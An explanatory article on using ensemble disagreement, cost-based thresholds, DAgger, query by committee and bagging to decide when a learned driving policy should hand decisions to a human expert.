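# Committee disagreement as a signal for when a learned policy should defer to a person

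## The decision to act or to ask

A committee, often called an ensemble, is a group of machine-learning models trained for the same task. Committee disagreement is the extent to which their outputs differ for the same input. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to treat the input, and that a person should perhaps decide instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a gas-identification system in which two classifiers process the same stream of sensor data, and the system names the gas only once they agree.

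A car is a better running example here than a gas sensor, because a car's mistakes change what its camera records next. Suppose engineers record a careful human driver, pair each camera image with the steering and braking the driver applied, and fit a model to the pairs. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Fitting a policy to recorded demonstrations is called behaviour cloning. The human driver is the expert, though in many experiments a stronger program fills that role. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) counts heuristics and exact solvers as experts alongside human decision makers.

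At each moment on the road, the policy can either act or defer to the expert, handing over the current decision or control for a time. Most deferral methods compute a score for the current input and defer when the score exceeds a threshold.

### What a call to the expert is worth

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose that a wrong action costs C, that a call to the expert costs c whatever comes of it, and that the expert, once called, errs with probability h. Let p be the probability that the policy's own action is wrong on the present input. Acting then has an expected cost of p × C, and asking has an expected cost of c + h × C. Asking is cheaper when p × C > c + h × C, and dividing by C gives the rule:

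ask when p > c/C + h.

Suppose an error costs C = 50, a call to the expert costs c = 1, and the expert is wrong with probability h = 0.01. The threshold is then 1/50 + 0.01 = 0.03. If the policy has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected cost is 2.5 for acting and 1.5 for asking, so the car should ask. At 2%, the expected cost of acting falls to 1.0 and the car should carry on. Even a policy that gets inputs like this one right 96 times in 100 should hand over, because an error costs as much as fifty calls. With a worse expert, at h = 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.12 and the car should ask less often.

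In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved the same rule for cascades, in which one classifier passes hard inputs to a second that uses more compute. The best rule defers when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. They set the cost of an error to 1, so C does not appear in their version. They also note that, under mild assumptions, a cap on the share of inputs deferred is equivalent to charging some cost c per call. This is useful because a manager who cannot put a price on a call can usually say how many the staff can take.

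The derivation treats h and c as constants, but both can vary. Jitkrittum and colleagues examine deferral to a specialist, a second model that does well on some inputs and badly on others. Deferring whenever the first model has low confidence can then send the specialist inputs on which it does even worse. The same problem is likely with a remote operator watching a video feed, because fog that confuses the policy probably confuses the operator too.

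A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how quickly c can change. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers enough to add to the congestion. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any one time. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when unsure, and he blamed operational management rather than the cars' software.

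Each of those requests may have been reasonable on its own. But a car has to wait for an answer, and the wait grows when every car in the city calls at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on language models backed by human reviewers, accounts for this by giving the experts a queue of limited capacity.

Waymo's agents supply information, but the car's own system stays in control. Sims had to correct his article *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* on this point. These calls are therefore requests for advice rather than strict deferral, though the tradeoff between asking and acting is much the same.

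The rule also treats each decision in isolation. A car that calls for help halfway through a left turn across traffic has called too late, however high p is by then. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that help is most valuable to a language-model agent before an irreversible step, and that waiting provides more evidence about whether the agent needs help but risks it taking that step unaided.

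### The scores in use are not probabilities of error

The rule requires p, which is unknown in practice. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe their optimal rule as a theoretical construct because it relies on the true probabilities of the labels. Three kinds of score are used instead. A disagreement score grows as the committee members' predictions for one input diverge. A confidence score comes from a single predictive distribution, for instance its entropy, or its highest probability with the sign flipped so that a higher score means less certainty. A novelty score grows as an input becomes less like the training inputs, whatever the model predicts.

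A disagreement score of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance of error, so the threshold from the worked example does not apply to it. But if h is constant and the score ranks inputs in the same order as p, some threshold on the score still reproduces the ideal rule exactly, though it has to be found from data.

The decision does not require the exact value of p. When an error carries a loss of 1 and the expert is always right, the rule reduces to one that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains what this rule requires for two classes. With c = 0.2, a model should predict the positive class whenever that class's probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A score therefore has to order cases correctly, especially near the threshold.

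It is less clear whether disagreement gets the ordering right on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues doubt it, arguing that a vote among classifiers reveals ambiguity between classes but not where the training data were dense or sparse, and so cannot be used to reject novel inputs. That is a strong claim, because models trained with different random choices may either agree or differ far from their data, and only experiments can show how often they differ.

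### Asking for a label and asking for help

Researchers also use these scores in active learning, to choose which examples to have labeled during training so that the model reaches good accuracy with few labels. Deferral happens when the trained model is in use and is meant to avoid a mistake on the current input. Both select inputs where the model is uncertain, but as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, they do so for different reasons, and the two tasks can call for different inputs.

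Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car's camera cannot show whether the van is about to pull away. In demonstrations where the scene looked identical to the camera, drivers waited half the time and overtook half the time. One more label would barely change that split and would teach the policy almost nothing, even though p is near 0.5, far above 0.03.

Whether the car should defer then depends on h. A person at the wheel who can see the van driver getting back in knows what to do, so the call is worth making. A person who sees only the same camera image is guessing too. In that case p and h are equal, and asking loses c without improving the decision. Jitkrittum and colleagues list noisy labels among the conditions in which deferring on low confidence fails, because the model defers often and the expert does no better.

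Active learning and the decision to act also differ in how they treat outliers, such as images from a camera covered in mud. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that active learning does not seek outliers, because their labels do not improve the model, whereas a system deciding whether to act needs to detect them.

Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a standard introduction to the distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more relevant data would reduce. Hendrickx and colleagues illustrate the two with a coin that may be unfair. Before the first toss, nobody knows the chance of heads, which is epistemic uncertainty. After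 a thousand tosses the chance is known quite well, and the remaining uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric. Active learning should target epistemic uncertainty, while deferral decisions must take both kinds into account, provided the expert can help with them.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clean than the coin example suggests. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. In the van example, a second camera may remove the ambiguity, so it was irreducible only for a car with one camera. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects more broadly that the two terms cannot cover all the concepts researchers use them for, and that "epistemic" alone has had definitions based on density, information and variance. Saying that a paper measures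 epistemic uncertainty therefore does not specify what it measures.

When a person answers a deferred case, the answer is also a label that a system can train on if it keeps learning. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies such a learner, which trades off errors against queries. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* keeps its language model fixed and uses human reviews only to estimate where the model is accurate.

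### How a policy drifts away from its own training data

Deciding whether to act or ask is harder under distribution shift, when the inputs or their relation to the labels differ from those in the training data. Some shift comes from the world, like the dark signals in San Francisco, and some is caused by the policy itself. Shift can also come from changed dynamics, as when the same steering command moves the car differently on ice. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) treats changed dynamics separately.

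The careful driver in the demonstrations stayed near the middle of the lane. The cloned policy copies this well but not perfectly, and eventually drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The training data contain few images from there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong and may carry the car further out. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where a slightly misaligned grasp produces observations missing from every demonstration.

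A learned policy with error rate ε on the states the expert visits would be expected to make εT mistakes over T steps if its errors did not affect later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the policy can make as many as T²ε mistakes when errors do affect later inputs, because a first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it.

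In one cited example from sequence prediction, a wrong output stays wrong until a second mistake reverses it. The expected number of mistakes is exactly T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give 0.1. Doubling T to 200 nearly quadruples the figure, to 17.7.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not always help. Ross and colleagues used a human player's laps to train a controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. More data did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so no demonstration showed what to do right in front of one.

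Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the states that the learner visits:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let that policy run, mistakes included, and keep the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

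After several rounds, DAgger returns the policy that does best on validation. In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states. After 15 rounds on the kart track, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

The guarantee also improves, from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small on a wide road, but it can be as large as T beside a cliff, in which case the bound is no better than before.

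*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that cloning errors grow at most quadratically with the horizon in discrete settings but can compound exponentially in continuous control, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential growth. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with the horizon in its own tests, but it cites earlier experiments on similar tasks that found little growth when the policy class could represent the expert's behaviour. It suggests that the underlying cause may be misspecification, meaning that the model cannot express what the expert does.

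Gawas and colleagues found a compatible result in assigning patients to physicians, where DAgger helped mainly when the expert had information that the learner lacked. Both game experiments plausibly fit this reading, since the kart's controller was linear and Mario's expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Compounding is a real danger, but T²ε is a worst case, and a given policy may do much better.

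DAgger takes up the expert's time. Fifteen rounds on the kart track required about 15,000 labelled frames, presumably including many in which the kart was in no trouble. The learner also has to make mistakes to collect data on them, which is harmless in a game that returns the kart to the middle of the track after a fall. Basic DAgger has no rule for picking out the frames that need a person, either to label them afterwards or to take the wheel in time.

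## Query by committee in its original form

Well before DAgger, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed that a learner should ask a person for a label wherever the members of a committee disagree. This is active learning, so the rule chooses what to label, not when to give a person control. But the theory behind it gives a precise reason to treat disagreement as a sign of error and makes clear the conditions under which that interpretation holds.

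The method works with the version space, the set of all hypotheses in a model class that fit every label seen so far. A hypothesis is one complete rule for labelling inputs, for instance one setting of a model's weights. With two members, the procedure is:

1. Start with a version space that contains every hypothesis in the class.
2. Take the next unlabelled input from a stream.
3. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space and compare their labels for this input.
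4. If the two labels agree, discard the input and go back to step 2.
5. If they differ, ask the expert for the true label, delete every hypothesis that gets it wrong, and go back to step 2.

Both committee members fit all the labels so far, so they can disagree only where those labels don't determine the answer. In the general version, the committee has 2k members, and the learner requests a label only when they split evenly.

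### The high-low game

Seung and colleagues first tried the method on the high-low game, in which the learner seeks an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. For the car, let x be how close the vehicle in front is, from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). Suppose the driver brakes whenever x is above a personal threshold. If the driver did not brake at 0.4 but did at 0.6, the threshold lies between those values. The version space is the interval [0.4, 0.6], and in the game every value in it is equally likely.

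Let s be the share of the version space that lies below x. A random member brakes at x with probability s, so two random members disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). This probability is 0.5 at x = 0.5, where s = 0.5. It falls to 0.18 at x = 0.42, where s = 0.1, and to 0 at x = 0.7, where every member brakes.

Given only the labels, the driver's threshold can be treated as another random draw from the same interval, so the probability that a member disagrees with the driver at x is also 2s(1 − s). Freund, Seung and colleagues use this equality in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* to derive statements about error from statements about disagreement. The equality also gives the p in the cost rule for deferral. At x = 0.42, p = 0.18, which is above the earlier threshold of 0.03, so the car should ask.

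Deferral requires an estimate of s, however, and two members are too few to provide a good one. At x = 0.42, two random members agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong in about 11% of cases. A car that deferred only when two members differed would usually carry on when it should have asked. Using two members is less of a problem when choosing which inputs to label, because a missed input matters little if a similar one will come along. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, note that committees larger than two improve the method only slightly.

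### What a label is worth

The information gain of a label is −log₂ of the ratio between the size of the version space after the label and its size before. A label that halves the version space gains 1 bit. Suppose the learner asks about x = 0.42. With probability 0.1 the driver brakes there, the interval shrinks to [0.4, 0.42], and the gain is 3.32 bits. With probability 0.9 the driver does not brake, the interval shrinks only to [0.42, 0.6], and the gain is 0.15 bits. The expected gain is 0.47 bits. For any x it is

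H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at s = 0.5 and is zero when s is 0 or 1. The probability of disagreement peaks and vanishes at the same places, so a filter that keeps only disputed inputs tends to keep informative ones.

In this game the learner could ask about the midpoint every time, but with most models the version space has a complicated shape in many dimensions, and nobody can compute how much of its volume lies on either side of a given input. Drawing committee members at random from the version space estimates that split without computing the volumes.

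Labels for randomly chosen inputs become less informative as learning proceeds. If the version space has width V, a random input falls inside it with probability V, and the label of any input outside it is already known. The expected information gain is about 0.72 × V bits, which is 0.72 at the start, 0.14 when V = 0.2 and 0.002 when V = 0.003. An input on which two committee members disagree always falls inside the version space. Its expected gain does not depend on V, because every interval is a scaled copy of every other. Freund and colleagues put this gain at 7/(12 ln 2), or about 0.84 bits.

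A random member errs on a fraction V/3 of inputs. After n random labels the average error is 2/(3(n + 2)), so reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 665 labels. To reach the same error with the committee, V has to fall to 0.003, which takes 8.4 bits of information, or roughly ten queries.

Query by committee reduces only the number of labels needed. When V has fallen to 0.003, two committee members disagree on just one input in a thousand, and the learner has to discard the rest. Seung and colleagues count this as a practical drawback, since the time needed to find the next query is inversely proportional to the error. The method is worthwhile when unlabelled road footage costs almost nothing and the driver's time is expensive.

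### From one threshold to many weights

The second problem in the 1992 paper is the perceptron, a model that multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. One perceptron learns to imitate another, called the teacher, whose weights are fixed and unknown. As in the high-low game, Seung and colleagues found that the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels per weight with random examples, but exponentially with committee queries, at a rate set by the information gain.

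They derived these curves with an approximate method from statistical physics and checked them by simulation. To get random committee members, they trained two perceptrons in the ordinary way, then moved each one at random within the version space before presenting inputs. While there were few labels relative to weights, the committee did hardly better than random examples. The exponential advantage applies to the later stages of learning, and a policy trained on a small set of demonstrations may never reach that stage.

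In *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine*, Sollich extended the analysis to a two-layer network whose hidden units vote on the output. He took the limit of a very large committee, in which every query cuts the version space exactly in half. The error again fell exponentially, but at half the perceptron's rate, so the network eventually needs twice as many labels per weight to reach the same accuracy. The teacher had the same architecture as the learner and labeled every query correctly.

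High information gain does not guarantee low error, as a counterexample from Freund and colleagues shows. Suppose the driver has one braking threshold for dry roads and another for wet ones, each unknown between 0 and 1. The version space is now a rectangle. The error depends on the sum of its sides, while information gain depends on its area. A learner that constructs its own queries could query only dry roads, always at the midpoint. Each answer would halve the area and gain one bit. After ten queries the error would have fallen only from 0.333 to about 0.167, because none of them would have narrowed the range for the wet-road threshold. Five queries on each kind of road would have reduced the error to about 0.010.

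Query by committee avoids this by filtering inputs that occur naturally. Wet roads keep appearing in the stream, and the members keep disagreeing about them. Filtering also avoids queries that a person can't answer because they make no sense. When Baum and Lang let an algorithm construct images of handwritten characters for a person to label, many contained no recognisable character, according to Freund and colleagues.

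### The theorem of 1997

The general result depends on two properties of the learning problem. One is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way (d = 1 for a single threshold). The other is a lower bound g, in bits, on the expected information gain of a query, which must hold for every version space the algorithm can reach. The algorithm stops after its two committee members agree on a long run of consecutive inputs.

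Freund and colleagues proved that if d is finite and g is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops with an error below ε, after fewer than

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) × ln(4m₀/δ)

labels. Here m₀ bounds the number of unlabelled inputs it examines, and is the larger of 4d/(eδ) and (160(d + 1)/(gε)) × max(6, ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g)))². Because m₀ sits inside a logarithm, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

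The proof compares the information in the labels the learner requests with the information in all the labels in the stream. The labels of all m inputs would together carry at most about (d + 1) log m bits, a limit that grows ever more slowly as m increases. The n labels the learner requests carry roughly g × n bits or more. Since they are a subset of all the labels, they cannot carry more information than the full set, so m must grow exponentially with n. The stretches of agreement between queries therefore become exponentially longer. Disagreement becomes exponentially rarer, and by the equality above, so does error.

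The bound's constants are loose, but its growth rate is useful. For the high-low game with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 490 labels at ε = 0.01 and about 550 at ε = 0.001, though about ten labels are typically enough. Reducing ε tenfold therefore adds only about sixty labels to the bound, whereas random labelling would need ten times as many labels as before.

Each class of models needs its own proof that g is above zero. Freund and colleagues proved a lower bound of 0.672 bits, in any dimension, for a family of problems with a convex version space and uniform distributions. Their extension to perceptrons requires nearly uniform inputs and an initial phase in which the learner requests a label for every example, until the remaining weight vectors all lie within a cone around one direction. The extension multiplies the bound by α to the power 5d, where d is the dimension and α is the cosine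 of the cone's half-angle. In 100 dimensions, with a half-angle of only 8 degrees, the guaranteed gain is about 0.005 bits.

Behind all this stand four assumptions:

- The labels contain no noise.
- Some hypothesis in the class is exactly right.
- The members are random draws from the posterior, meaning the probability distribution over hypotheses given the labels so far.
- All inputs, in training and in use, come independently from one fixed distribution.

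### The conditions and a neural policy

Human drivers sometimes give wrong labels, and query by committee handles them badly. Suppose the true braking threshold is 0.5 and the driver, distracted, brakes at 0.45. The version space shrinks from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.4, 0.45], which excludes the true threshold. At x = 0.48, every committee member now brakes although the driver would not, and disagreement is zero. The learner will never query 0.48, because it queries only points where members disagree. Random labelling would eventually have sampled that region and exposed the contradiction.

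In *Asking Intelligent Questions*, Sollich (1995) analysed learners that assume the wrong level of noise. He found that their queries can mislead them so badly that they do not get as close to the teacher as they could, even with unlimited labels. He calls this outcome "self-confirming hypotheses". Letting the learner estimate the noise level from the data reduced the problem. Freund and colleagues left the noisy case open and suggested that it might need larger committees and finer definitions of disagreement.

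The assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right fails whenever the expert uses information the policy lacks, such as a siren that the driver hears but the camera does not record. Sollich and Saad (1994), in *Learning from Queries for Maximum Information Gain in Imperfectly Learnable Problems*, studied learners too simple to match their teacher. Queries chosen to be most informative about the teacher led to higher error than random examples, because they were chosen without regard to the learner's own performance.

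Of the four assumptions, a fixed input distribution is the one that a policy in use most obviously violates, because its own actions move it to states that the demonstrations never covered. The theorem then no longer guarantees a low overall error rate, since a long run of agreement on ordinary roads is little evidence of accuracy near the kerb. But the equality between disagreement and error at a single input never depended on how often that input occurs. If training had covered only x below 0.4, the version space would be [0.4, 1], and members would disagree at x = 0.7 exactly as often as they erred there. Disagreement therefore remains trustworthy if only the inputs shift and the other three assumptions hold, but not if the right answer changes, as when ice makes the driver brake earlier.

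That makes it most important that the members are fair draws from the posterior. Some inaccuracy is tolerable. Freund and colleagues allow the learner's prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any labels, to be wrong as long as it doesn't understate the probability of any set of hypotheses by more than a constant factor. Their bound on the error grows by the square of that factor, so understating by a factor of 3 could turn a guarantee of 1% into one of 9%. But a training method that never produces certain hypotheses understates their probability without limit, so the bound no longer holds.

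Fair draws are hard to obtain even for simple models. A perceptron's version space can be treated as a convex body, which random walks can sample, but *Query by Committee Made Real* (Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby, 2005) still describes sampling as the computationally demanding step of the algorithm. Its method reduces the computation by projecting the problem onto a low-dimensional space and sampling there with a "hit and run" walk, which repeatedly picks a random direction and moves to a random point along it. The method also covers nonlinear models built on kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs.

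A neural network's version space is not convex in general. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights usually changes it. In their earlier paper, Freund and colleagues argued that the theory still covers layered networks with smooth units, because a version space that has shrunk far enough around the right weights is nearly convex. They also called their assumption of a noiseless, learnable rule "unrealistic". A modern policy has so many weights that very different settings can fit all its training data, so its version space probably never shrinks in that way.

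The bound is of little use for neural networks. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, and g = 0.672, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n₀ is about half a billion labels. Each label would change the version space, and the learner would have to sample it again. Seung and colleagues observed that ordinary training produces a single point in the version space and no information about the rest. Practical committees use several such points, obtained for instance by bagging, which trains each member on its own resampled copy of the data. The theorem does not guarantee that these members disagree as often as they err.

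## Building a committee by resampling the data

Engineers usually have only one set of demonstrations, and ordinary training turns it into one policy. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", produces several policies from the same recordings by changing which examples each one sees. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, gave the procedure:

1. From a training set of N examples, draw N examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The result is a bootstrap sample.
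2. Train a model on that sample.
3. Repeat both steps with a fresh sample for each further member.
4. For a new input, average the members' outputs if they are numbers, or take a vote if they are classes.

Breiman wanted the average or the vote, which is often more accurate than a single model. A deferral rule instead uses the spread of the outputs before step 4 combines them.

### What each member misses

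A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N. The N draws are independent, so the whole sample misses it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 0.349 for N = 10 and 0.366 for N = 100, and it approaches 1/e, or 0.368, as N grows. Each member therefore trains on about 63.2% of the distinct examples, and repeats make up the rest of its sample.

Suppose the demonstrations include one encounter with cattle on the road, where the driver stopped. In a committee of ten, about 3.7 members will on average have trained without it. For an event that occurs k times in a large training set, a sample misses every occurrence with probability of about e^−k, which falls quickly:

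| Times in the training data | Chance that one sample misses all of them | Average number of ten members without it | Chance that some members have seen it and others have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.7 | 99% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.4 | 77% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

Suppose also that members stop for cattle if their sample contained the encounter and drive on otherwise. A rule that defers whenever at least two of the ten members dissent would then defer to a person in about 93% of committees. The majority vote is less reliable, because in about 12% of committees most members never saw the cattle.

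A school bus that appears ten times in the demonstrations is in almost every sample, so the members are unlikely to disagree about it. A traffic signal without power that appears in no demonstration is missing from every sample, so resampling can't create a contrast between members trained with it and members trained without it. The members may still disagree about the signal, because their samples differ in other ways that can affect how each model extrapolates, but all ten may also drive through it.

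These counts assume independent examples, but video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, five seconds of cattle become 50 nearly identical frames. If engineers resample individual frames, a member misses all 50 with probability e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22, so the committee loses the useful split between members that trained on the cattle and members that didn't. Resampling whole drives preserves that split because all the frames from a drive are included or left out together.

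The size of the sample matters too. Breiman tried samples of 2N examples, which leave out only 14% of the data, and found no gain in accuracy. For the car, that change would reduce the average number of members trained without the cattle from 3.7 to 1.4. *Multiscale Bagging and Its Applications* (Shimodaira, Kanamori and colleagues, 2011) treats the sample size as adjustable and finds that the best value depends on what the votes are for. For finding inputs close to a decision boundary, the best size is the limit of infinitely large samples. For building a confidence set of class labels, it is minus N, which makes sense only as an extrapolation from real sample sizes.

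### Accuracy and disagreement are different goals

Bagging improves accuracy only if the learner is unstable, meaning that small changes in the training data can change the model a lot. Breiman counted decision trees and neural networks as unstable, but counted nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, as stable. On waveform, a simulated three-class problem with a lowest achievable error rate of 14%, bagging 50 trees reduced the error rate from 29.1% to 19.3%. Bagging nearest-neighbour classifiers left the error rate unchanged to the first decimal on all six data sets he tried.

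For numerical outputs, the size of the gain has an exact expression. At any one input,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of the members.

Suppose the correct steering angle is 2 degrees and four members propose 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their average squared error is 6, which is the sum of the squared error of their average proposal, 3 degrees, and the variance of the proposals. The first is 1 and the second is 5. Averaging removes the variance, which is also a natural disagreement score. But the variance doesn't show how far the average proposal is from the correct angle. If all four members had proposed 6 degrees, the squared error would be 16 and the disagreement zero.

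However, the accuracy gained from bagging is a poor guide to how much a committee's members disagree. Breiman explained the nearest-neighbour result by noting that the vote can change only if the nearest example is missing from at least half the samples, which is very unlikely in a large committee. But about 37% of the members lack that example, and they will vote differently if the next-nearest one has a different label. A committee of nearest-neighbour policies would therefore disagree about the cattle even though bagging did not improve its accuracy.

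The two goals also call for different committee sizes. On the waveform data, ten trees brought the error down to 21.8%, and Breiman saw practically no benefit beyond 25. A disagreement score needs more members to detect rare dissent. If 5% of the models the procedure could produce would dissent on some input, a committee of ten is unanimous about 60% of the time, and a committee of fifty about 8%. Ten votes can measure dissent only in steps of 10%, which is coarse when the deferral threshold is as low as the 3% chance of error in the earlier example.

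A split vote can overstate the risk of error. Breiman gives a case with two classes in which the first is correct 90% of the time and a model trained on a fresh data set predicts it 60% of the time. A single model is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A large committee would vote for the first class and be right with probability 0.90. Two random members disagree 48% of the time, close to the single model's 42% error rate but far above the vote's 10%. If the car acts on the vote, its engineers should calibrate the threshold against the vote's errors. When most members favour the wrong class, voting raises the error rate.

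### Query by bagging

Abe and Mamitsuka (1998), in *Query Learning Strategies using Boosting and Bagging*, made query by committee practical by replacing the random draws from the version space with bagged models. Their query by bagging works as follows:

1. Train a committee by bagging on the examples labelled so far.
2. Take a random set of candidates from the unlabelled inputs.
3. For each candidate, compute the margin, which is the number of votes for the most popular label minus the number for the second most popular.
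4. Ask the expert to label the candidate with the smallest margin, add it to the training set and return to step 1.

With ten members, a 6–4 split has a margin of 2 and a 9–1 split has a margin of 8, so the learner requests a label for the scene with the 6–4 split. If the car's unlabelled footage contains more cattle, those scenes are likely to be chosen, because having only one labelled encounter splits the committee. Once two more are labelled, an average of only 0.5 of the ten members have no cattle example, and the learner selects other scenes.

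Each bagged member is trained without about 37% of the labels and may contradict those labels, so it may lie outside the version space. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

Abe and Mamitsuka used C4.5 decision trees to compare bagging with boosting, which trains members in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier members got wrong. They judged boosting better, according to *Active Learning via Ensembles* (2020), a student's course report that reimplemented both. In the student's tests, which used a simpler type of model, boosting diverged when the learner chose from 50 candidates but roughly matched bagging when it chose from 100. These tests covered only a few small data sets, so they are weak evidence that the ranking depends on the settings.

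In *Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning*, Melville and Mooney (2004) ran a broader test with committees of 15 decision trees on 15 data sets from the public UCI repository. They compared query by bagging with a baseline that trained a committee called Decorate on randomly chosen examples, and counted how many labels each method needed to reach the error rate that the baseline achieved near the end of its training.

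| Data set | Random labels, Decorate | Query by bagging | Active-Decorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 492 | 267 | 144 |
| Credit-g | 498 | 213 | 495 |
| Diabetes | 234 | 114 | 201 |
| Sonar | 125 | 186 | 99 |
| Labor | 13 | 26 | 12 |
| Vowel | 840 | never reached it | 477 |

Across 15 data sets, query by bagging needed fewer labels than the baseline on seven and more on another seven, and on the last, vowel, it never reached the target. Part of the difference probably reflects the final model rather than the choice of examples to label, because the baseline used a different committee, which Melville and Mooney had earlier found more accurate than bagging on small training sets. Körner and Wrobel (2006) also found that query by bagging depends heavily on the measure of disagreement, more so than query by boosting or Active-Decorate.

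Active-Decorate uses a Decorate committee to choose which examples to label, and on average it needed 78% as many labels as the baseline. Decorate makes its members differ by training each new one on all the real data plus artificial examples whose labels tend to contradict the current committee. It rejects a new member that raises the committee's error on the training data. With ten training examples, Decorate committees were significantly more diverse than bagged ones on 14 of the 15 data sets.

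A crude model generates the artificial examples by drawing each attribute independently, so they can combine attributes in ways that no real example does. The dark signal case requires something similar, because resampling alone can't provide examples of anything absent from the recordings.

Query by bagging also requires a lot of computation, because it trains a new committee for every batch of labels. With ten members and 500 single queries, that means 5,000 training runs. This is practical with decision trees, but Breiman warned in 1996 that repeated training of neural networks could take many days, though the members can train in parallel. A committee built only for deferral needs training once, and most of its computation comes later, because every decision requires an output from every member.

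### Why neural networks dropped the resampling

Training a decision tree twice on the same data normally gives the same tree, so a committee of trees has to get its variety from differences in the data or from added randomness. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data usually produce different networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell relied on this randomness alone in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017), training every member on the full data set and averaging the predictions. This method, called a deep ensemble, became the standard way to build a committee of neural networks.

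They left out the bootstrap because it gives each member only about 63.2% of the distinct examples, and neural networks need a lot of data. Resampling adds some variety, but this is less useful where training already produces varied models. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues had compared the two approaches on image classification in *Why M Heads Are Better than One* (2015). Networks with different starting weights and the full data made a more accurate committee than bagged networks, and they too attributed the difference to the missing examples.

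The missing data is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (2020), Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran adjusted for the number of distinct examples, and bootstrapped committees still showed no benefit over simpler baselines. For these networks, the extra variety from resampling seems to help little, even without the loss of data.

Those results concern the accuracy of the combined prediction, which can be a poor guide to what disagreement reveals, as it was with nearest-neighbour classifiers. Suppose the driver in the one recorded encounter with cattle was distracted and failed to stop. All ten members of a deep ensemble train on that encounter, and if they all fit it, they will agree to drive on. In a bagged committee, the three or four members that never saw it might brake because of what they learned from other obstacles.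 Resampling tests whether a decision depends on a few particular recordings, while new starting weights test how far it depends on chance in training. For deferral, it may well be worth losing some accuracy to learn whether a decision depends on a few recordings, and comparisons of accuracy do not settle whether it is.

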